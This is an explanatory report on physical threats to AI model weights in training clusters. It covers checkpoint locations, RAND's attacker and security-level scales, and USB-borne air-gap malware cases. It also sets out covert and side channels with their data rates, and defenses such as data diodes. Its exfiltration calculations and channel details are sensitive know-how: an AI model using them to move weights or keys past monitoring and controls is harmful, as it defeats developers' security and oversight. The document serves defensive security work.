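# Physical attacks on AI model weights and training clusters: the public record and the defenses

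## Where model weights sit in a training cluster, and who can reach them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by passing enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a large group of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers slightly at every step. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model, remove its safety training and use it unmonitored. Discussions of weight theft usually focus on hacking, but thieves can also attack the equipment physically. They might open a server, alter a part before delivery, plug in a device, pick up stray signals from nearby or walk out with a drive.

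Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model at less than half a cent. RAND counted one leading model, or two on a looser reading, that had already leaked beyond recall, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

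Weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. People can pass on a research idea in conversation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, draws the same contrast, describing weights as concrete files in well-defined locations.

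### The path of the weights through a cluster

A training cluster is a data center, or part of one, in which accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic) work together on a single model. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Each server holds several of them, along with network cards, some local drives, and an ordinary processor that has its own memory, called host memory.

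During training, the working copy of the weights is in accelerator memory. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so software splits it across many, which constantly exchange results over links inside each server and between racks. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a review of how well common security standards fit such clusters, concludes that they fit these links poorly. The links lack the points where security software on a corporate network would inspect passing data, and their traffic is so heavy that monitoring methods from office IT may not work at all.

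Data moving from an accelerator to a drive generally passes through host memory. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving the state of training runs, reports that the connection from accelerator to host is orders of magnitude slower than the accelerator's own memory, and that several accelerators usually share it. Engineers therefore copy the weights into host memory in pieces and let the write to disk finish while training continues. In one published system, *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which covers the training of a model named Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that write took a little over two minutes each time.

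Training runs fail often because chips crash, and occasionally a whole cluster goes down. So the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume. *FlashNext-RL* describes two kinds. The full checkpoint was 923 gigabytes because it included everything the training software needs to pick up where it stopped. The smaller one, about 225 gigabytes, held only the weights in the form used for running the model, and is the only one of the two that someone needs to run it.

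The team wrote its full checkpoints to the training server's own drive, which took about 70 seconds, and accepted that it would lose the checkpoint if the server had to be replaced. But the copy would still exist on the drive that someone carried away from the rack. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of the server and neighboring servers, and moves the larger base copies to remote storage. This speeds up recovery but leaves the weights in more places. The Foundation for American Innovation's review describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for long runs and a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing standards do too little to control access to them.

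Weights also sit in copies that nobody planned to keep. RAND lists backups, research teams' local copies, checkpoints left over from training and forgotten "temporary" copies. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people working on defenses against states. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, she said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected that to become rarer. Companies also deliberately copy a finished model to research systems, internal tools, public-facing servers and sometimes a customer's own premises. Copies can also remain on failed and retired drives. Companies have repeatedly thrown out drives without destroying the data on them, which RAND calls an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

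Stored copies of the weights should normally be encrypted. RAND includes this in the lowest of its five security levels, and the next level up calls for stronger encryption, with the keys kept in a dedicated management system. The same applies to weights crossing the internet or any other untrusted network. Encryption seems less consistent inside the cluster. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that an analysis by the firm Lava Labs found the fast links between chips and between servers are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. This is one press account of one analysis, and it gives no figure for how often this happens.

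Data in host memory is usually unencrypted. Data in the accelerator has to be unencrypted, at least while it is being used, because no practical method lets a chip multiply encrypted numbers anywhere near as fast as training needs. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while in use, reduces the number of places where the weights are exposed but does not eliminate them. Encryption can therefore make a discarded drive useless to whoever finds it, but it protects much less against someone who can get inside a running machine.

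### Who has hands on the equipment

People can reach the equipment long before it holds any weights. Manufacturers make the chips, boards, network cards, cables, power supplies and cooling units, and shippers and warehouses then have custody of them for days or weeks. IAPS names tampering before installation as one of three neglected threats to AI data centers, and its concern covers cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. It considers parts made in China especially risky, but sees risk in parts from elsewhere too. Buyers have limited power to demand better security because only a few companies sell the specialized hardware. Builders and electricians then work behind walls and under floors that the eventual occupant may never open again, which is one reason IAPS wants security designed in from the start.

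Once the cluster is running, technicians frequently open racks to deal with failed chips and drives. Administrators do some maintenance remotely, using a small controller on each server to restart the server or update its built-in software over a separate management network. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating that network as one of the most sensitive in the building, because a compromise there can spread across the cluster.

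Cleaners and guards don't work on the computers, but they enter the rooms. RAND warns that an attacker can use any service with access to the room, even one unrelated to the sensitive system. The last group is the developer's own staff, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many of them should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

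Many of these people don't work for the company that owns the model. If a developer rents space or computing from a data center operator, the guards and technicians answer to the operator or its subcontractor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guideline on AI data center security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft says that operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility in buildings with several tenants, and it devotes more of its text to the operators. IAPS had complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and the draft is a first step toward one.

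### What a theft requires

A weight thief has to reach a system that holds or handles the weights, read the weights (or a key that unlocks them), and carry the data out. Most physical attacks accomplish only part of that. A contractor with a badge can reach the machines but may be unable to read anything on them. A burglar who steals an encrypted drive has carried the data out but can't read it without the key. A covert channel, through which malicious code already inside a system deliberately signals data out, accomplishes only the last step. When assessing an alarming demonstration, it helps to ask which of these steps were shown and which were assumed.

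In principle, a defender can stop the theft by reliably blocking any one of them, but has to do so for every copy of the weights. RAND points out that a system can be well protected in every other way and still lose its weights because a less secure copy exists somewhere else.

Encrypting the weights means that a very short key must be kept secret instead of a huge file. A strong key is 256 bits long, while a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. Many specialists think it infeasible to extract full weights through a side channel (unintended leakage, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals secrets), because such leaks are slow and the weights are so large. But RAND notes that the same leak could be fast enough to extract a key. Some keys decrypt the weights, while others prove a user's identity to the system, which then grants access to whoever presents them. A decryption key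 is useless without the encrypted file, so a thief needs both. Still, losing the key weakens the protection on every copy it decrypts, including backups and old drives that people handled less carefully because they were encrypted.

The difference in size matters because of a simple formula for how long it takes to move data:

time = size in bits / rate in bits per second

Time is in seconds. Size is the number of bits the attacker needs, which is eight times the number of bytes. Rate is the sustained speed of the slowest link in the path. The table gives the transfer time for a key, a file the size of the *FlashNext-RL* weights, and a terabyte.

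| Rate | 256-bit key | 225 GB of weights | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | about 4 minutes | about 57,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| 890 bits per second | under a third of a second | about 64 years | about 285 years |
| 1 million bits per second | under a millisecond | about 21 days | about 93 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | under a microsecond | 30 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |

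The second row is not arbitrary. RAND offers 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit on what may leave a server where researchers run their own code on the weights. That works out to about 890 bits per second. (RAND's text says about 100 bits, apparently having divided by the seconds in an hour and stopped at bytes.)

The size in this calculation should be that of the smallest version an attacker would find useful, which may be much smaller than the file on disk. Models still work reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits. The 225-gigabyte file uses 16 bits per weight, so rounding would shrink it to about 56 gigabytes and divide every time in its column by four. An attacker might also find part of a model useful. RAND advises assuming an effective size no more than a tenth of the real one.

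Data moves quickly inside a cluster. The *FlashNext-RL* checkpoint, for example, was written to disk at roughly 100 billion bits per second. The size of the weights therefore protects them only where data has to leave the cluster through a slow channel, such as a rate-limited network connection. A network limit doesn't slow someone who carries the weights out on a drive, which takes only as long as copying them and walking out.

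### Ranking attackers and defenses

Security staff can specify which attacker they have in mind by using RAND's five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. RAND sorts operations into these classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The resources given for each class are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Matching defense |
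|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 can likely thwart OC3 |
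| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of OC4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of the public | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most of OC5 |

The wording is deliberately weaker at the bottom because RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or working toward SL3, but she stressed that this was her own impression and that no lab publishes its security level.

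The scale is convenient but hides some differences that matter for physical attacks. OC3 includes both a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled employee with a badge. RAND defends this grouping because the two cost about the same to defend against, though the defenses only partly overlap. The budgets can also mislead, because an intelligence service that already has the tools and trained staff pays far less for one more operation than it would cost to mount one from scratch.

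### Where physical attacks fit among RAND's 38 vectors

RAND also listed 38 "attack vectors", techniques that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. It interviewed 32 experts (the conclusion says 31) from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the literature for real uses of each technique. A vector made the list if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts testified to real cases that were not public, or if a majority of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely. RAND then asked the experts how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, and adjusted the scores over further rounds and workshops. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

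Four of the nine categories are conventional computer security attacks: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. Bypassing it can involve physical access, for example to a forgotten backup or an unwiped drive. A fifth category covers techniques specific to AI, including tampering with the accelerators.

Most of the physical attacks are in the other four categories. "Unauthorized physical access to systems" has seven vectors, ranging from entering a server room or leaving infected USB sticks for someone to find, to defeating locks and cameras, to armed break-in and military takeover. One of the seven, the penetration of hardware security, includes attacks on a chip or its memory. "Nontrivial access to data or networks" has three vectors: crossing an air gap (the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside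 world), side channels, and eavesdropping or wiretaps. Supply chain attacks include equipment altered before delivery and vendors who have access to information. Human intelligence covers bribed, coerced or planted employees.

The 2026 follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keeps the nine categories and lists 44 vectors. It adds several, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, that are better suited to stealing ideas than stealing files.

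The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed most about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the crossing of air gaps, and especially sharply about side channels and whether some attackers have a large standing stock of undisclosed software flaws. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The disagreement persisted in the follow-up study two years later. Among its 20 participants, some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. They were discussing how to protect research ideas rather than weights, but the measures are much the same.

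Public cases can't settle the argument because many attacks never become public. RAND cites a count in which almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 disclosed US data breaches had some physical element, but warns that the count may define "physical" differently. The count also covers only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. The best-resourced operations tend to run for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known cases therefore undercount attacks, especially those by the most capable attackers. Expert testimony fills some of the gap, but outsiders can't check it, and the experts who have seen the most attacks are the most restricted in what they can disclose.

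## Malware carried across air gaps on USB drives

An air gap stops an attacker from reaching a computer over the internet, but people still have to bring in software updates and new data and take out results. Since at least 2005, attackers have hidden malware on the USB drives that carry these files. The victims in the best-known cases are the US military, an embassy and a uranium enrichment plant, none of which is an AI developer.

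### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

In the fall of 2008, the US military found a worm, a self-copying program, on its classified networks. Two years later, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn revealed that it came from a flash drive that someone had plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East, and he blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The Associated Press (2010) quoted him as calling it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD*, from CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces an account of a later talk in which Lynn said that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. The worm crossed between the networks during what sounds like an ordinary file transfer.

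The worm, known as Agent.btz, was not advanced. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a "very low" risk. It relied on autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. Turning autorun off, or banning thumb drives, would have kept the worm from spreading. Even so, the military needed nearly 14 months to clean it out. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

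It is unclear who sent the worm and whether it stole anything. Some people suspected Russia, but some of the troops who cleaned it up doubted that any government was responsible. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but would not say which one. He wrote that it had spread undetected, without saying for how long. An officer who worked on the clean-up said nobody could tell how much information the worm had collected or whether any had got out. The classified networks had very few connections to the internet, so the worm would have had difficulty sending data out. Agent.btz shows that malware can get into an isolated network by accident or with little skill, but not that the attackers got data back out.

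Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was built for one target, the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The worm entered on a USB device, exploited a Windows flaw and eventually destroyed many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had been circulating for about a year when an antivirus company found it. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* repeats the common belief that US and Israeli teams led the operation, which neither government has acknowledged.

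The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019, citing anonymous intelligence sources, that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who gained access to Natanz by posing as a mechanic, gathered information about the plant and helped deliver the Stuxnet worm. If that is right, the attack depended on a trusted visitor as well as on software, and the plant would have needed controls on both visitors and software.

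Stuxnet also differs from weight theft in that its attackers needed to get a small program in to wreck the centrifuges, whereas a weight thief needs to get an enormous file out.

### ESET's study of 17 frameworks

The broadest evidence comes from a report by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which compared all publicly known malware built to cross air gaps. It counted 17 "frameworks", sets of malicious programs that together pass data secretly between an isolated computer and the attacker. The oldest and newest were about 15 years apart, and four had surfaced in the first half of 2020.

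All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or autorun to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from there. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers signaling across a gap by sound, radio or similar means, although researchers regularly publish new ways to do it.

Most of the frameworks worked without a knowing accomplice on site. The attackers first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer in the same organization, often by email. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When the same person later used the drive on an isolated machine, the malware gathered files and stored them on the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected computer, the malware sent the files to the attackers. For the few frameworks that involved no connected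 computer, ESET infers that an operator or collaborator prepared the drive, ran the malware and collected the results in person.

The attackers often had little control once the malware was inside. About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so their makers had to decide in advance what to look for. The others could also receive commands, but most accepted only a few, such as collecting files that match a pattern.

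ESET considers all of the groups responsible to be advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and well-resourced attackers who usually work for or with a state. Among the suspects, Urgent Communications lists a South Korean group, two groups based in China and one probably affiliated with the US National Security Agency. Their common purpose was espionage. Even Stuxnet collected information about engineering projects for Siemens industrial software on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*.

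Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. USBStealer dates to at least 2005, but researchers first described it publicly in 2014. Security companies discover much of the malware they find through reports their products send from customers' computers, and ESET points out that air-gapped computers send none.

Because of this blind spot, the count of 17 is probably too low, and attacks that never touch a connected machine may be the most undercounted. ESET was also looking only for malware, so its study would not include an employee who copied files onto a drive by hand. The finding that every framework used USB drives is strong evidence about how malware crosses air gaps, but weaker evidence about how data leaves isolated networks in general.

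### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

A later case is closer to a complete theft. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes two operations by the spying group GoldenJackal. ESET detected the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. The group also repeatedly attacked a government organization in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

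At the embassy, the attack on the isolated machine began when someone mistakenly opened a program disguised as a folder on a USB drive. After that, the attack only required people to keep carrying the drive back and forth. The malware recorded details of the isolated computer, passed them to the attackers through a connected one, and brought back new programs to run. In the second operation, the group used some infected machines to collect files and others to process them, pass on instructions or send data out.

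GoldenJackal's tools extracted data including emails, encryption keys, images, archives and documents, according to Tech Monitor. ESET does not link the group to a government, though SecurityWeek notes small overlaps with the Russia-linked group Turla.

ESET found the newer tools in May 2022, when the known attacks on the EU organization began, but could not at first tell whose they were. It identified the earlier attack on the embassy only after linking the tools to GoldenJackal, and published that case in October 2024, five years after the attack began. The attacks on the EU organization continued for almost two years after ESET first saw the tools.

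State-backed groups are still developing malware that crosses air gaps on USB drives. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and named Ruby Jumper. Zscaler attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a North Korean-backed group. One of its tools uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated machines and stolen data back, while another spreads the infection by replacing files on a drive with lookalike shortcuts.

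The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Park takes this as a sign that the target was someone interested in North Korean media. He names no victim, reports no stolen files and does not say how long the campaign had been running. His analysis is good evidence of what the group can build but gives little indication of how well the tools have worked.

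### How far the cases carry over to model weights

For now, these attacks have limited relevance to AI developers because much of what they run is not air-gapped. RAND assumes that frontier models generally have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An attacker who can reach a copy over the network does not need a USB drive. The attacks are more relevant to systems that developers deliberately isolate, such as the network in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard.

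On a network like that, the size of the weights would make the methods ESET documented harder to use. GoldenJackal's malware hid stolen files on a drive that somebody was carrying for another reason. Emails and keys take up little room on such a drive, but the smaller *FlashNext-RL* checkpoint was 225 gigabytes. Carrying it on a drive with 50 gigabytes free would take five trips, and carrying a terabyte would take 20. The drive's owner would probably notice that it was full. At 100 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for a USB drive, copying 225 gigabytes would also take about 38 minutes, and copying a terabyte would take nearly three hours.

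An employee who wants to steal the weights faces fewer obstacles, because they can choose a drive that is large and fast enough, and drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket. The size of the file therefore gives real protection against theft that relies on an unwitting courier, but little against a willing thief with access to a working port.

The malware would also have to run on a machine that can read the weights. All 17 frameworks were built only for Windows, while training clusters run almost entirely on Linux. That would stop those tools, but a state could write others. Limiting what each machine can read is a more durable defense. RAND notes that most people who use the weights don't need unrestricted access to the full set, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. Malware on a researcher's computer could then get only what the interface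 provides.

None of this protects small secrets such as a decryption key, a password or a description of a training method, which fit easily on any drive. GoldenJackal stole encryption keys among other files. For an AI developer, the closest match to the documented cases is the theft of a key or a research document from an isolated network. Sabotage does not require moving large files either, as Stuxnet showed.

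### Banning and inspecting drives

ESET calls removing or disabling the USB ports on every isolated machine "the ultimate protection", but accepts that some organizations need them. The Pentagon banned thumb drives in November 2008 and lifted the ban in February 2010. Such a ban should be easier to keep in a training cluster than in an army or an embassy, where office workers exchange files all day, because hardly anyone needs to plug a drive into a server full of accelerators. The main exception is repair work, for which a developer could provide a few ports that stay locked until someone approves their use. The ban would also need to cover devices disguised as cables or other accessories, and it wouldn't stop a technician from pulling out the server's own drives.

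Organizations that must use USB drives often allow only approved models. This keeps out drives that staff have found or brought from home, but it makes the approved model a target. Kaspersky (2023) found that attackers had been spying on governments in the Asia-Pacific region through a type of USB drive with built-in hardware encryption, which the governments used because it was secure. IT-Online reports that in a later case, Kaspersky found malicious code in the access software of a secure drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed. The code stole files from the protected part of the drive and spread to other drives of the same type. Encryption protects the files on a lost drive, but not after the user has unlocked the drive on an infected computer.

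ESET also recommends cleaning every drive before it goes into an isolated machine and blocking programs from running directly off removable drives. Blocking seems more dependable, because a scanner mostly detects malware that researchers have already seen, and some of these frameworks went unseen for years. Blocking also works on new malware, unless the malware exploits a flaw to get around it.

Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the ESET study, told Dark Reading, in an article that Urgent Communications reprinted in part, that many of the frameworks exploited Windows flaws for which a patch already existed. Up-to-date machines would have forced the attackers to find or buy an unknown flaw, or to fall back on less efficient methods. But updates also have to cross the air gap, so defenders must open the same route that attackers use. A single controlled entry point, where staff check that each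 update comes from its maker, is safer than letting administrators bring in updates on their own drives.

### One-way transfers

A one-way transfer station replaces the hand-carried drive. It uses a device, often called a data diode, whose hardware can pass data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Software cannot reverse the flow because the detector end has no hardware for sending data back.

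A diode that only lets data in allows the isolated network to receive updates but gives malware inside no way to send data back through it. All 17 frameworks that ESET studied needed a return path, which such a diode would have cut off unless a USB port offered another. Malicious code could still have come in, so the station has to inspect incoming data. A diode that only lets data out can send logs to a monitoring team without letting commands in, but it could also let out stolen data.

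Weights complicate this arrangement because a finished model usually has to leave the isolated network before customers can use it. Day to day, a developer can allow only a small amount of outgoing data and treat anything larger as an alarm. RAND notes that large files are easier to monitor. But releasing a new model legitimately transfers as much data as stealing it would, so a limit that blocks theft also blocks the release. The developer therefore needs a separate procedure for releases, in which more than one person approves the transfer, the file is encrypted before it leaves, and its destination is recorded.

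No public case involves a determined attacker trying to get past a one-way station. The argument for using one rests on how the hardware works and on the fact that the known malware relied on something the hardware would remove.

### Finding connections nobody intended

Diodes and disabled ports offer little protection if the network has another connection to the outside. Networks called air-gapped sometimes have a few such links, as the Pentagon's classified networks did in 2008. Others acquire them by mistake, for example when a technician plugs a cable into the wrong socket, connects a laptop with its wireless switched on, or forgets to remove a link needed only during installation. These mistakes are more dangerous for weights than an infected thumb drive is, because an ordinary network cable can carry a terabyte in hours without repeated trips.

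Routine tests can catch such links. The defender tries to reach the outside from inside the isolated network, checks for wireless signals where there should be none, and compares the equipment and cabling with the approved plan. The tests have to be frequent because a repair can create a new link. They also depend on a complete inventory, which Strategic Command lacked when it searched for Agent.btz. In a large cluster, the inventory has to include each server's remote-maintenance controller, which keeps working when the rest of the server is switched off.

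## Leaking data from isolated computers by sound, light, radio and power

A computer with no network connection and no usable USB port still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and the current it draws changes as it works. Any of these can carry data to someone nearby.

A covert channel needs malicious code already on the computer, while a side channel needs only an observer, though discussions of this danger often mix up the two. Measures that keep malicious code out, such as blocking programs on USB drives, therefore prevent covert channels but not side channels. The code behind a covert channel can send any file it can read, whereas someone observing a side channel learns only what the hardware happens to reveal.

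### The history of TEMPEST

Governments learned about side channels first. During the Second World War, the US found that a Bell Telephone device used in encrypting its most sensitive teleprinter messages leaked information through radio emissions. The government later used the name TEMPEST for both the study of such leaks and the measures against them. The National Security Agency has released some of the protection standards, but its methods of spying on emissions are still secret.

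According to RAND, the first unclassified paper on the subject did not appear until 1985. That year, Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a cathode-ray monitor from its radio emissions. *Reflecthernet* (2026), a paper mainly about a hardware implant, notes that later studies found similar leaks from digital video connections such as HDMI.

Spies have used side channels in real operations. RAND recounts that the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The agency had to understand the machine in advance and have a room within earshot. A US Navy security manual from 1988 warned that foreign governments were continually attacking secure American systems to exploit their emissions.

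The equipment has become cheaper since then. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. It also cites a 2023 paper showing that passwords could often be identified from the sound of typing, recorded through a phone's microphone. An attacker might not have to come near the building to do this, because malware on an employee's phone could record the sound.

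### Covert-channel experiments

Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many of the best-known covert channels. *Mind the gap*, a university profile of his work, quotes him as saying that everyone was discussing how to get into isolated computers and no one was discussing how to get the information out. He and his colleagues have received data through fan noise, changes in air temperature, and a drive light visible through a window to a drone's camera.

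Guri's more recent experiments include *RAMBO* (2024), a radio channel that carries hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), a sound channel that needs no loudspeaker. In a survey, Guri (2024) argues that skilled state-level groups could use such techniques without anyone noticing. His SmartAttack (June 2025) uses a smartwatch to pick up ultrasound from an infected computer. Notebookcheck's *Smartwatch attack can steal data from air gapped computers using inaudible signals* points out that secure sites often ban phones but control watches less tightly.

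Other groups have reached higher speeds and longer distances. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) reports a radio channel with a maximum range of 87.5 meters or a maximum rate of 21,600 bits per second. Xiao, Feng and Han's *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* describes MagWhisper, which signals through a GPU's magnetic field. The fastest published channel, described in *TrojPix* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, uses radio emissions from a monitor's video cable and has a reported peak of 8.1 million bits per second.

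The table compares these channels with earlier ones, using figures that Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues collected from the literature. Most of the names are those researchers gave their experiments. A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The last column shows how long it would take to leak a terabyte (eight trillion bits) at the highest rate given.

| Experiment and medium | Rate, bits per second | Distance | Laboratory conditions | Time for 1 TB |
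|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper (heat) | 0.002 | 0.4 m | No wall in between | Over 100 million years |
| Fansmitter (sound) | 0.25 | 1 m | Microphone nearby | About 1 million years |
| AcousticMesh (ultrasound) | 20 | 19.7 m | No wall in between | About 13,000 years |
| *ODINI* (2018) (magnetism) | 10 to 40 | 0.2 to 1 m | Worked through a Faraday cage | About 6,300 years |
| MagWhisper (magnetism) | 133 | Up to 0.35 m | Consumer GPUs; slower from inside a Faraday cage | About 1,900 years |
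| GSMem (radio) | 2 to 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 m | No shielding | About 250 years |
| PowerHammer (power line) | 1,000 | 2 m | Receiver on the power line | About 250 years |
| CTRL-ALT-LED (light) | 3,330 | 9 m | Clear view of the lights | About 76 years |
| *TEMPEST-LoRa* (radio) | 21,600 | 87.5 m | Rate and distance are separate records | About 12 years |
| BitJabber (radio) | 300,000 | 3 m | Can pass through walls | About 10 months |
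| TrojPix (radio) | 8.1 million | 20 m | Monitor switched on | About 11 days |

The table's figures are only a rough guide. Where it gives a range, the two papers report different figures for the same experiment, and for GSMem they differ by a factor of 500. Researchers also often quote their best speed and best distance together. TrojPix's maximum range is 208 meters, but the team recovered only a single packet of data at that distance, outdoors. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) notes that the team measured speed and range separately, and that TrojPix can extract data from a machine but can't be used to break into it.

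All of these experiments began with the researchers' program on the computer and a receiver already in place. Neither MagWhisper nor TrojPix needs administrator rights, so restricting ordinary users' privileges would not stop them. Allowing only approved programs to run would be more effective. Watching the screen would not help against TrojPix, because none of 50 volunteers could see any change while it ran. MagWhisper has to use the GPU to send data, and monitoring software can look for that activity. An attacker can reduce the GPU load, but the data rate falls roughly in proportion.

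The newest experiment, *SPECTER* (2026), shows how restrictive the conditions can be. One of its receivers needs a direct view of lights or other visible changes on a device attached to the computer. Another receiver picked up the signal by radio, but with its antenna touching the USB cable.

No public report documents a real theft through any of these channels. ESET found none in its study of air-gap malware, and RAND says that data usually leaves isolated networks on USB drives. RAND does list badBIOS, supposed malware that a security researcher described in 2013 as communicating by ultrasound. Nobody else confirmed that it existed.

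The lack of known cases is some reassurance, but attacks could have gone undetected. A radio transmission leaves nothing in the network logs, and security companies see little of what happens on isolated machines. Attackers may also have had no need for these methods, since USB drives worked and carried more data. If a developer blocks USB drives, attackers have more reason to try something else.

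### Sending a file and sending a key

Apart from the fast channels at the bottom of the table, most channels carry less than 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

Even the heat channel could send the key in about 36 hours. Xiao and colleagues used MagWhisper to send a private key and some personal information. The key file was 256 bytes, eight times the size of a 256-bit key. They sent it once through a 25-centimeter concrete wall and once from inside a Faraday cage, at rates of 41 to 72 bits per second. It arrived intact with error correction. At the lower rate, a file of that size takes about 50 seconds to send. The magnetic sensor cost around $3.

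TrojPix complicates the argument that weights are too big to leak. At its peak rate, it could send the 225-gigabyte *FlashNext-RL* file in about two and a half days. In the longest file test, it sent 10 megabytes over 10 meters in 41.6 seconds, or about 2 million bits per second. At that speed, the *FlashNext-RL* file would take ten days and a terabyte about a month and a half. A patient attacker could wait that long, and a compressed copy would take less time.

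However, the real transfer would take longer, because the program stops sending whenever someone uses the machine. The sending computer would also need access to the full weights and a monitor that was switched on. Servers in a training cluster normally have no monitor, so a researcher's workstation is a more plausible source, which is another reason not to keep full copies of the weights on workstations.

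IAPS lists covert channels among the ways attackers might take weights out of a data center. But the published transfer rates mostly support RAND's view that the realistic target is a key, which is small enough to leak through almost any of these channels.

### Side channels on AI accelerators

Researchers have also looked for side channels in the chips that run AI models. They have had more success recovering a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) than its weights. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, by Maia, Xiao and colleagues, shows how to infer the kinds of layers in a network from the magnetic field of the GPU running it.

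ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in 2026, works from farther away. It uses an antenna that fits in a bag and has a range of up to six meters, even through walls, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that it recovered layer structures with up to 97.6 percent accuracy. The attack recovered the architecture but not the weights, and it did not involve breaking into servers, despite the Popular Science title.

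Researchers at North Carolina State University obtained similar information by placing a probe near a Google Edge TPU, a small chip for running models on devices outside data centers. PYMNTS's *AI Signal Vulnerability May Invite Model Theft* reports accuracy of up to 99.91 percent, which also refers to the model's structure. Gizmodo's *How to steal an AI model without actually hacking anything* reports that the team had to compare its measurements with others taken while different models were running. An architecture is worth protecting, but someone who steals it still has to pay to train the model.

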